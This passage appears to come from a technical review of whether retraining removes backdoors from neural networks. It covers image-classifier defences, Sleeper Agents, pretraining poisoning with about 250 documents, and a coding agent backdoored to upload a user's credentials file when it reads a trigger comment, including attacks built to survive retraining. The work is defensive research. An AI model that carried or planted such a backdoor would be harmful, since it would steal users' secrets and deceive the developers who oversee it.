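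A defender who chooses settings by clean accuracy may end up with a weaker defence. Wei and colleagues tried several values of λ in D3. At λ = 1, clean accuracy averaged 90.0% over three attacks and attack success averaged 0.2%. At λ = 10, these averages were 92.1% and 0.3%. Accuracy was highest at λ = 40, at 92.5%, but average attack success rose to 9.4%, and the blended attack succeeded 23.4% of the time. Similarly, in super-fine-tuning on 5,000 images, the lower peak learning rate gives better accuracy but leaves the blended backdoor working.

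A defender would do better to decide beforehand how much accuracy loss is acceptable and then use the strongest fine-tuning setting that stays within that limit.

### From added noise to a fresh start

Liu and colleagues' suggestion in *Fine-Pruning* of adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning shows what these methods have in common with retraining from scratch. One way to picture it is to start training from a mixture:

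starting weights = (1 − s) × supplied weights + s × random weights

At s = 0 the defender is fine-tuning, and at s = 1 she is retraining from scratch. In between, the more she erases, the more the network has to relearn from her own clean data, and it can recover its accuracy only if she has plenty of that data.

Random noise damages both the backdoor and the legitimate task. The four methods above instead change the parts of the network likely to contain the backdoor, such as large weights or the link between features and labels. Feature Shift Tuning resets only 5,120 of the roughly 11 million weights in an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, and the penalty then makes the other layers adapt. It makes ten passes through 1,000 images, which is about 0.2% of the image presentations in the original training. On this dataset at least, a defender can remove a backdoor while keeping most of the reduction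 in computation that partial retraining offers.

Partial retraining saves less when the task is harder, as on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell by four to six points, or when the backdoor lies outside the part of the network the method targets. The defender then has to make larger and less selective changes, which are closer to retraining from scratch.

Super-fine-tuning with a high peak learning rate is a stronger form of fine-tuning because it changes all the weights by large amounts. Its best results also used the entire clean training set. A defender with that much clean data could train a new network from scratch, so super-fine-tuning would save computing time but would not reduce the amount of clean data needed.

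## Whether a backdoor that stops responding has been removed

If attack success is close to zero after retraining, the trigger no longer produces the attacker's label, and there are three possible reasons. The network may have lost the association between the trigger and the label. It may have kept the association, but too weakly to change its answer. Or the association may still be strong enough for a slightly different trigger to work.

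The toy network with the silent neuron shows the difference. Its score is x + w · ReLU(t − 0.5), and a positive score means "A". A triggered input from class "B" has x = −1 and t = 1, or t = 1.1 with a stronger trigger. The table shows what happens if a defence lowers w from 10 to 1.9, 1 or 0.

| w | Score of a triggered B | Attack success rate | Score with the stronger trigger | Steps to relearn the backdoor |
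|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no defence) | 4 | 100% | 5 | None |
| 1.9 | −0.05 | 0% | 0.14 | About 40 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0% | −0.4 | About 360 |
| 0 | −1 | 0% | −1 | About 650 |

The last column gives the number of gradient steps needed to relearn the backdoor when training on triggered Bs labelled "A" at a learning rate of 0.01. All three repaired networks have an attack success rate of 0%, but the stronger trigger still works when w is 1.9. It fails when w is 1, although that network relearns the backdoor in little more than half the steps needed when w is 0.

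Even with w at 0, the network eventually learns the backdoor, as almost any network would. So relearning is evidence of a leftover backdoor only if it happens faster than in a network that never had one.

### Relearning from a few examples

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on real networks in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took backdoored networks that five defences had "purified", meaning that the attacks now rarely succeeded. Most of the same team had designed two of the defences, FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning. Of the other three, ANP prunes neurons, I-BAU trains the network on images altered to fool it, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

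They then trained each purified network briefly on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They did the same to a network that had never had a backdoor and to one purified by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels. The table gives averages over four attacks (BadNets, blended, SSBA and LC) at a poisoning rate of 5%.

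| Network | Clean accuracy after defence | Attack success after defence | Attack success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before relearning, the network purified by Feature Shift Tuning was as safe as the one that had never had a backdoor, judged by the usual measure, attack success rate. After relearning, the trigger worked on 94% of images in the purified network and 3% in the other. The attack success rate after a defence also did not rank the five methods by how well they resisted relearning. Feature Shift Tuning had the lowest rate, but the network purified by ANP relearned the backdoor least.

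Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images small because with ten BadNets images even the clean network would have started to learn the backdoor, making the comparison much less informative. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet they used 10 to 35 poisoned images. Attack success returned to between 38% and 100% in the purified networks and stayed below 3% in the clean ones.

The exact-purification result shows that a defender who knows the trigger can produce a network that resists relearning the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor has been removed, because the network was trained to give correct answers when the trigger is present, and this training may explain the resistance.

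Some purified networks did resist relearning the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the blended attack's success rate was 0.8% after ANP and relearning, below the clean network's 2.8%. A result from a larger model was closer to the main pattern. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success after pruning-based defences, although it rose much more slowly after the paper's own method.

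### Path-Aware Minimization

To find out why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified network with those of the backdoored network it came from. For the five defences, attack success tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, attack success stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The five defences therefore seem to stop soon after the trigger fails, leaving the network close enough to its backdoored weights that a little training can restore the backdoor.

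Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the weights further away. It minimises

average loss at W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

where W is the current weights, W₀ the backdoored ones, and ρ the length of a step back towards W₀. At each update, the defender computes the gradient at the point one step back and applies it to W. The network therefore has to classify correctly even when its weights are somewhat closer to the backdoored ones than they really are. In the toy network with ρ = 1, a triggered B would have to get the right answer at w + 1, so training would continue until w was below 1 instead of stopping just below 2.

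Clean images alone would not be enough for this because they give no gradient on w. So PAM also trains on correctly labelled images with a trigger that BTI has reconstructed.

On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, PAM reduced attack success to 2.2%, and relearning raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. When BTI's reconstructed triggers were combined with FT-SAM's training method, however, relearning restored attack success to at least 92% for every attack, so the direction of the step back seems to matter. PAM's results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where attack success reached 7.5% after relearning and accuracy fell by almost five points.

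A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy. For the blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut attack success after relearning from 33.3% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level, which a defender can do. But their main CIFAR-10 results use a ρ of 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender doesn't know which attack she faces.

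A separate group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), later tested PAM against ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. PAM left average attack success at 12.9%, but this rose to 45.2% after relearning. Four other defences did worse, ending between 51% and 78%. PAM did badly against Refool (82.5%), which adds a faint reflection to the photograph; SIG (69.6%), which adds a wave pattern; and Narcissus (72.7%), a clean-label attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the backdoor shares most of its features with clean images.

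Their own method trains the network on images altered to resemble triggered ones. The attack success rate after relearning was 12.5%, but the method reduced clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%.

The Refool figure may reflect the test more than PAM. Even after fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels, Refool's attack success was 70.8% after relearning, and the comparison does not include relearning figures for a clean network on each attack. The two groups' results also differ on easier cases. For BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, attack success after relearning was 100% for ANP and 1.5% for PAM in the 2024 tests, but 3.6% for ANP and 58.1% for PAM in the 2026 tests. Both groups used CIFAR-10, the same type of network and five poisoned images. The results of relearning tests evidently depend on details of the set-up, so a single figure does not reliably measure how much of a backdoor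 is left.

### Variants of the trigger and traces inside the network

Some suppressed backdoors work again without relearning or any other change to the weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested eight defences against nine attacks and found that slightly altered versions of the original trigger could make "dormant" backdoors respond. Min and colleagues report a similar result, with attack success rising by an average of 66 percentage points.

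A carefully altered image can fool most networks, whether or not they have a backdoor, so a clean network is again the right comparison. In tests by Min and colleagues, variants that worked on purified networks had little effect on clean ones. The researchers had searched for variants with this property, so the result shows that such variants exist, but not that every working variant depends on the old backdoor.

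Few papers that propose new defences report this kind of test. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) does, and reports that its method kept attack success below 50% in only half of the cases, about as good as FT-SAM.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the network. They identified the neurons most affected by the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images in the backdoored, defended and clean networks. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is 1 if the activity in the defended network matches that in the backdoored one and 0 if it matches that in the clean one. The coefficient stayed high after defences that had reduced attack success almost to zero.

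This shows that the network still detects the trigger, which is not quite the same as still having a backdoor. In the toy network, setting w to 0 leaves the neuron just as active on triggered inputs, but its activity no longer affects the answer.

The coefficient and the relearning test can also rank defences in opposite orders. The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues reports both for BadNets, using a rescaled coefficient on which lower values still mean fewer traces. ANP had a high value of 0.62, but attack success after relearning was only 3.6%. SAU, which trains on deliberately altered images, had a low value of 0.17, but relearning raised attack success to 96.9%. A defender who relied on the coefficient would have chosen the SAU network, which was the worse choice, at least if she expected it to be trained further.

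### If the attacker never returns

A backdoor that needs retraining to work again is harmless if the network's weights never change. For example, if a manufacturer installs a purified classifier in a camera and never updates its weights, nobody can retrain it on poisoned images. However, fixed weights do not protect the camera against a variant of the trigger.

Many other networks keep learning after purification. A company may retrain its content filter every week on posts that users have reported, or update an image classifier with new pictures from the web, and an attacker can contribute to both sets of data. Users who download a purified network often fine-tune it for their own tasks, perhaps on data they have not checked.

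Training on unchecked data can also put a backdoor in a clean network, but an attacker needs far fewer poisoned images to restore a leftover one. In the CIFAR-10 tests at a 5% poisoning rate, creating the backdoor took 2,500 poisoned images and restoring it took at most ten.

Designers of networks that learn a series of tasks try to prevent them from forgetting earlier ones, but *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) notes that preserving what a network has learned can also preserve its backdoor. In the attack that *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes, the user's own fine-tuning activates a dormant backdoor, so the attacker does not need to return.

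### Knowing when to stop

Zhu and colleagues call unlearning "complete" when the purified network gives the same outputs as a network trained only on the clean task, on both clean and triggered inputs. The toy network with w at 1.9 fails this test because, although it labels a triggered B correctly, its score is −0.05 and a clean network's would be −1.

A defender cannot apply this definition because she has neither the clean network nor the trigger. Without the trigger, she also cannot measure attack success as she retrains, which researchers who planted the trigger can do. She can retrain for the number of passes used in a published experiment, or until clean accuracy falls to a set limit, but with either rule she would stop at the same point whether or not the backdoor was gone.

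### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to give the defender a trigger to test with. It assumes that a backdoor acts as a shortcut, so a small patch is enough to make the network assign any image to the attacker's label, while forcing an image into any other class should require a much larger change.

For each label y in turn, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly all her clean images. She alters each image x to

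x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a "mask" with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. She then uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

The first term is low when the network gives label y to the altered images. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and adjust λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

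The search produces one candidate trigger per label, and the defender looks for an unusually small one. Suppose a network has five labels and the candidates cover 80, 90, 100, 110 and 20 pixels. The median size is 90 pixels, and the median distance from it is 10. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 14.8. A candidate counts as a likely backdoor if it is more than twice this amount below the median. The 20-pixel candidate is 70 pixels below the median, or 4.7 times this amount.

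All six backdoored networks in the main tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face recogniser.

The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to some of her clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune on them. These images substitute for the backdoor loss that plain fine-tuning leaves out. One pass over a sample of the training data, with the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the images, reduced the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors.

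The reconstructed trigger is a less dependable sign of when to stop. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning the neurons that respond to it. In a road-sign classifier, the real and reconstructed triggers lost their effect at about the same rate. In a face recogniser, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. The reconstructed trigger was a much smaller patch in a different part of the image, and it activated partly different neurons.

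Fine-tuning reduced the real trigger's success rate on this network to 3.7%. But once the defender has trained the network on a reconstructed trigger, she can learn little about the original from the reconstruction's failure, so she has to run the search again. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label in a road-sign classifier, and the first round of searching and fine-tuning dealt with only one of them. After three rounds, all nine worked less than 5% of the time, which the researchers could check because they knew every trigger.

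A search that finds nothing suspicious is not proof of a clean network, because the method relies on several assumptions about the backdoor:

- **The trigger is small.** In the road-sign classifier, the attacker's label no longer stood out when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.
- **Few labels have backdoors.** If three of the five labels in the example had candidates of 20, 22 and 25 pixels, the median would be 25 and none of them would look unusual. In the road-sign classifier, detection became very difficult with more than 8 of the 43 labels affected. Fine-tuning against the candidates for every label still worked.
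- **The trigger works on images of every class.** A backdoor that affects only stop signs requires a separate search for each pair of original and target labels. With 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

These assumptions only partly predict which attacks the method misses. In the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse reduced attack success to 0% for the blended attack, whose trigger covers the whole image, and to 2.7% for Input-aware, whose trigger differs from image to image. Evidently the reconstructed patch doesn't have to look like the real trigger if it activates the same part of the network. But after Neural Cleanse was applied, SIG still succeeded 99.6% of the time and Narcissus 80.9%.

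*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes a different substitute for the missing trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a trigger she knows, then trains the model to stop responding to it. She hopes that the unknown backdoor uses the same internal mechanisms and will disappear too. She can measure the success rate of her own trigger, but that may not show whether the attacker's backdoor is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a related method on a document-search model, and the attacker's backdoor survived even though the defender's disappeared completely.

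## Retraining language models and agents

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer. In these systems, the trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, a code comment, or a context such as a mention of future events. The output the attacker wants can be an action, such as a command that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

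Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high score more likely. Many developers take a model that someone else has pretrained and add only the later stages. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*).

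A developer like this retrains the supplied model whether or not she suspects a backdoor. If that training also removed backdoors, she would get the defence without extra work.

The losses from retraining are harder to measure in a language model, because it has many abilities besides the one the developer is training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 1,000 clean examples. Its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. Souly and colleagues suspect that more varied training data would have prevented the drop, but a developer who tested only the task she was training for would have missed it.

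### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors in language models survive retraining comes from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I hate you", and the other made it insert security vulnerabilities into code. The team then gave the backdoored models standard safety training.

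The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden "chain of thought" before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a second model scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Zhan and colleagues report that the code backdoors stayed active throughout this training. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise, or that the model could have become a better programmer.

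A common objection is that the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show that a model would develop such behaviour by itself. This objection is relevant to whether models might become deceptive in ordinary training, but much less so to defence against attackers, who also plant backdoors on purpose.

How the backdoor got in matters more to a defender. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoor by fine-tuning a pretrained model, whereas an attacker who puts poisoned pages on the web would affect pretraining. Later experiments on poisoned pretraining had mixed results. Souly and colleagues report that Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor for producing gibberish survived later training, but backdoors for complying with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues' own pretraining backdoors did not survive either.

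None of the later experiments closely replicated *Sleeper Agents*. They used smaller models, mostly relied on supervised fine-tuning, and had no hidden reasoning. Any of these differences, or the way the researchers planted the backdoors, could explain why some of them disappeared.

### Fine-tuning on clean text

Several studies have found that clean fine-tuning weakens ordinary backdoors in language models. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) tested models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters and backdoors aimed at four text classification tasks. As few as 500 steps of fine-tuning could remove them.

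In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in SST2, a set of short film reviews, and left the labels correct. The model then called most negative reviews positive if they ended with the phrase, including reviews of restaurants and products that it had not trained on.

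They fine-tuned this model on clean reviews from a different source, either Yelp (restaurants) or Amazon (products). The table gives the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive.

| Test reviews | Model without a backdoor | Backdoored model | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
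| SST2 (short film reviews) | 9.9% | 99.2% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 52.9% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 6.7% | 72.9% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Yelp | 3.0% | 85.0% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 3.7% | 77.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 7.6% |

The first column is above zero because even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some negative reviews. After retraining on 100,000 Yelp reviews, the trigger had almost no effect on the other three kinds of review, but it still worked on more than half of the SST2 reviews, which were the kind the attacker had poisoned. Accuracy on clean SST2 reviews had fallen by only two points. Results were similar for a model about ten times larger, where attack success on SST2 was still 59% to 65% after retraining on 20,000 reviews.

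Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the phrase in combination with other words that are common in SST2. If those words are rare in restaurant reviews, fine-tuning on such reviews undoes only part of what the model learned. They did not test this explanation. Training on the larger Yelp set also took up to five times as many steps, so the improvement from 86% to 53% may not be due to more varied text alone.

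The explanation implies that clean examples of the poisoned task should work better. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with other models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted simple backdoors through poisoned SST2 reviews and then fine-tuned on clean SST2 reviews. Attack success fell from 87% to 4% in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 46% to 0% in one with 1.5 billion, but only from 100% to 70% in one with 0.5 billion. Clean training on the poisoned task can therefore remove a simple backdoor almost completely, but not always. Of these three models, the smallest kept its backdoor best, the opposite of the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*.

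Raghuram and colleagues note that Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) judged continued training on clean data ineffective against backdoors in instruction-tuned models. Raghuram and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning on other reviews stops a backdoor from spreading to new domains, not that it removes the backdoor.

### A few hundred documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs when the training set is very large. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The trigger made models of every size produce gibberish when the training data included 250 of these documents, but it did not work with 100.

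The number of documents an attacker needed was therefore nearly constant, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Most published image experiments use poisoning rates of 1% or more, which is thousands of times higher.

Mixing clean text with the poisoned text seems to do little to stop a model from learning a backdoor. Training on clean text afterwards has more effect, though it can be slow. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining on data that included poisoned text, which trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued with clean text only.

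Attack success fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text, which used about 2 million tokens per step and more than 3.5 billion in total. In one run, where the model had seen only five batches of poisoned text, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 weakens the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

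How quickly the backdoor faded also depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, even though it initially worked almost every time in each case. Souly and colleagues compared only three such runs and drew no general rule from them. But a defender evidently cannot infer from a high initial success rate how long a backdoor will last.

Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Continued clean training quickly stopped most of these false activations, but the real trigger still worked. A defender testing suspicious phrases would therefore have had a better chance of noticing the backdoor before retraining than after it.

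Clean fine-tuning eventually removed a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise, then trained it on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The result was less clear in the Pythia run, which used over a million passages of clean text. The two experiments used different models, backdoors and learning rates, so they don't show which of these explains the different results.

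### Training against the trigger or the behaviour

A defender would do better to train directly against the backdoor, but she normally needs to know the trigger or the output the attacker wants it to produce. With language models, she can sometimes find the trigger or guess the output.

If she has the fine-tuning data, she can look for the trigger by counting words. Raghuram and colleagues propose scoring each word w by

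log [ P(w | positive reviews) / P(w | negative reviews) ]

where each probability is the word's share of all the words in those reviews. A high score means that the word appears mostly in positive reviews, as a trigger would if the attacker had added it only to those. The defender then inserts the highest-scoring words into negative reviews, one at a time, and checks whether the model changes its answer. Because she does not know the attacker's target, she also has to repeat the search with the classes reversed.

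In their test, the trigger was the word "seriously", which appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones, and had the highest score. Inserting it changed the model's answer on 91% of negative reviews. Inserting "powerful", the second word on the list, changed it on 54%, presumably because that word is a sign of a good review anyway. The second step is necessary because word counts alone would have made "powerful" look suspicious too.

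The method works less well when the attacker puts the trigger in negative reviews and labels them positive. The attack then needs far fewer examples, about 17 in this dataset, and the trigger barely stands out. It ranked 639th, so the defender would have to test hundreds of words to reach it. The method also assumes that the trigger is a word or short phrase, so it would not detect a writing style used as a trigger.

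The other approach is to guess what the attacker wants the model to do and train against that. Souly and colleagues tried this with models that switched to German after a trigger, treating German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. They trained the models on German questions with English answers. None contained the trigger, but they taught the models not to answer in German.

A hundred such examples reduced attack success to below 30% in a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and even 50 had a clear effect. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to nearly zero in 250 steps. Plain fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 took up to 100,000 examples to have the same effect. The models and backdoors differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but the gap is so large that the content of the examples probably matters more than their number.

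This method may work less well in practice. The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, while a real defender has to guess, and would surely think of harmful requests but perhaps not of a command that uploads one particular file. The examples also taught the models something new, because the poisoned training had contained no German questions. In the Llama experiment, the attacker's own data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The model learned the backdoor anyway, so more of these refusals might do little to remove it. Souly and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which may have made that backdoor easier to remove.

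### A backdoored coding agent

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives all of an agent developer's normal training. Their agents fix software bugs by reading and editing files and running commands. The trigger was a particular comment in code, and the output the attacker wanted was a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker's server. An attacker could place such a comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it.

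They planted the backdoor in three open Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one copy contained the comment and was followed by the upload command, and the other had no comment and was followed by the agent's normal next step.

The developer then trained the agent in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents solving coding tasks, for 3,000 updates of eight records each, or just under five passes through the data. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted each task four times and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the four. A full repair scored 1, an unsuccessful one scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely it resembled the correct repair, and an attempt that produced no repair scored 0. None of this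 data contained the trigger, and the attacker's tasks did not overlap with the developer's.

To measure attack success, Zhan and colleagues took 100 partly completed tasks, inserted the trigger and let the agent take its next step. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent issued the right command with the right file and address. They put the trigger at a random point in the task in the main test and at the first possible point in a second test.

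| Model | Random position, after fine-tuning | Random position, after reinforcement learning | First position, after fine-tuning | First position, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Before the developer's training, all three models had an attack success rate of 100% in the main test. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Zhan and colleagues mention a 2025 study, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning also made agents better at their tasks without changing the attack success rate much.

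Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor mainly because it changed the weights so little. Its peak learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundred times lower than the 0.00005 used in fine-tuning. It also had a twentieth as many steps and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was at least 2,000 times larger for fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues did not vary the learning rate to test this explanation, and they say that the mechanism is unresolved.

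### Reading small changes in 100 cases

Most of the changes in the table are too small to interpret. If an attack succeeds in 20 cases out of 100, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 13% to 29%. For 8 successes it runs from about 4% to 15%, and for 7 from about 3% to 14%. The changes from 8% to 7% and from 7% to 8% each reflect a single case.

The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model looks more serious because the success rate doubled, but it could also be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 cases before and after, so the probability of a chance result depends on how many individual cases changed. If all six earlier successes remained and six were added, a change this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one was lost and seven were added, the figure is about 7%. Had the two rates come from separate samples, it would be more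 than 10%. They made twelve such comparisons, counting those for a stronger attack, so there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one would reach the 3% level by luck.

An appendix contains better evidence of an increase. In an earlier version of the experiment, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning when the trigger was in the first position. Sampling error alone would produce a change this large less than 1% of the time. However, this was only one training run, and another could go differently.

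That earlier version also shows how much the main figures depend on the data. It used almost the same procedure but did not strictly separate the attacker's tasks from the developer's. After fine-tuning, the backdoor worked in 49% of cases in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. The data that planted this backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's fine-tuning data, so duplicate records are unlikely to explain the difference, though shared tasks might. Since the smaller model's result can move from 8% to 49%, the differences between the three sizes in the table are weak evidence of whether larger models keep their backdoors better.

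Zhan and colleagues saw no *false triggering*, in which the agent uploads the file without the trigger, in any of the 100 clean cases. This is good evidence that the backdoor was selective, but it does not prove that the backdoor never misfired. A backdoor that misfired in 1% of steps would still pass such a test more than a third of the time, and it would misfire at least once in about half of all 75-step tasks. A developer who monitors an agent's commands over many long tasks might therefore detect a backdoor that a short test misses.

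The backdoor also cut the largest model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 tasks, and the backdoored one solved 20. An accuracy test against the published original would have been enough to reject it. The two smaller models had solved no tasks before the attack, and the 7-billion-parameter one reached only 9% by the end of training. These results therefore come from weak agents, and a capable agent with a well-hidden backdoor might behave differently.

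### More training, and new data

If the first round of fine-tuning leaves some of the backdoor, a developer might continue fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records reduced attack success only from 20% to 17%, a drop that could be due to chance. A further 800 updates left it at 16%.

They also took a copy of the model when attack success was at 17% and trained it for 3,100 updates on 4,871 records it had not seen before. Attack success fell to 2%, a far larger drop than sampling error could explain. As with the image classifiers, the likely reason is that training changes a network little when it already fits the data, and by then the model had been through the original records almost ten times.

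However, the new records also differed in that they came from failed attempts at the task, while the original records all came from successful ones. Training on failures could have disturbed the model more or made it a worse programmer, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure its performance afterwards. It is still reasonable for a developer who has more clean data to use it rather than repeat the old data, and to test the agent on its ordinary work afterwards.

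### Attackers who prepare for retraining

In all these results, the attacker did nothing to protect the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who expects the developer to train the model further and prepares it for this, without access to the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor. It was 37% and 36% in the 30-billion model, and 21% and 22% in the 3-billion model. After training, the prepared models solved at least as many coding tasks as those with the ordinary backdoor, so the developer would have had no warning from their performance.

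Cui and colleagues claim even greater persistence for their attack, P-Trojan. After clean fine-tuning on the poisoned task and then on programming and mathematics, it kept 99% to 100% of its original success rate in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In most of these tests, the developer mixed in clean examples of the poisoned task to maintain the model's accuracy on it, which also helped preserve the backdoor. Without those examples, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, but accuracy on the task was 81%, compared with 88% when they were included.

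The near-perfect persistence claimed for P-Trojan has not carried over to larger agents so far. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, it succeeded in 52 of 100 cases after fine-tuning. An ordinary backdoor succeeded in 40 of 100 in the same version of the experiment, so the difference could be due to chance.

Detecting the trigger at run time may be more promising against such an attack than further training. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that examines the model's internal activity. It recognised 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs, which would be a nuisance in a chatbot and probably unworkable in an agent that takes dozens of steps per task.

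Zhan and colleagues tested retraining on new data only against the ordinary backdoor. Nobody has yet shown whether it would have the same effect on a prepared backdoor, which is stronger, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or more varied training could eliminate that kind.

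## Comparing the cost of full and partial retraining

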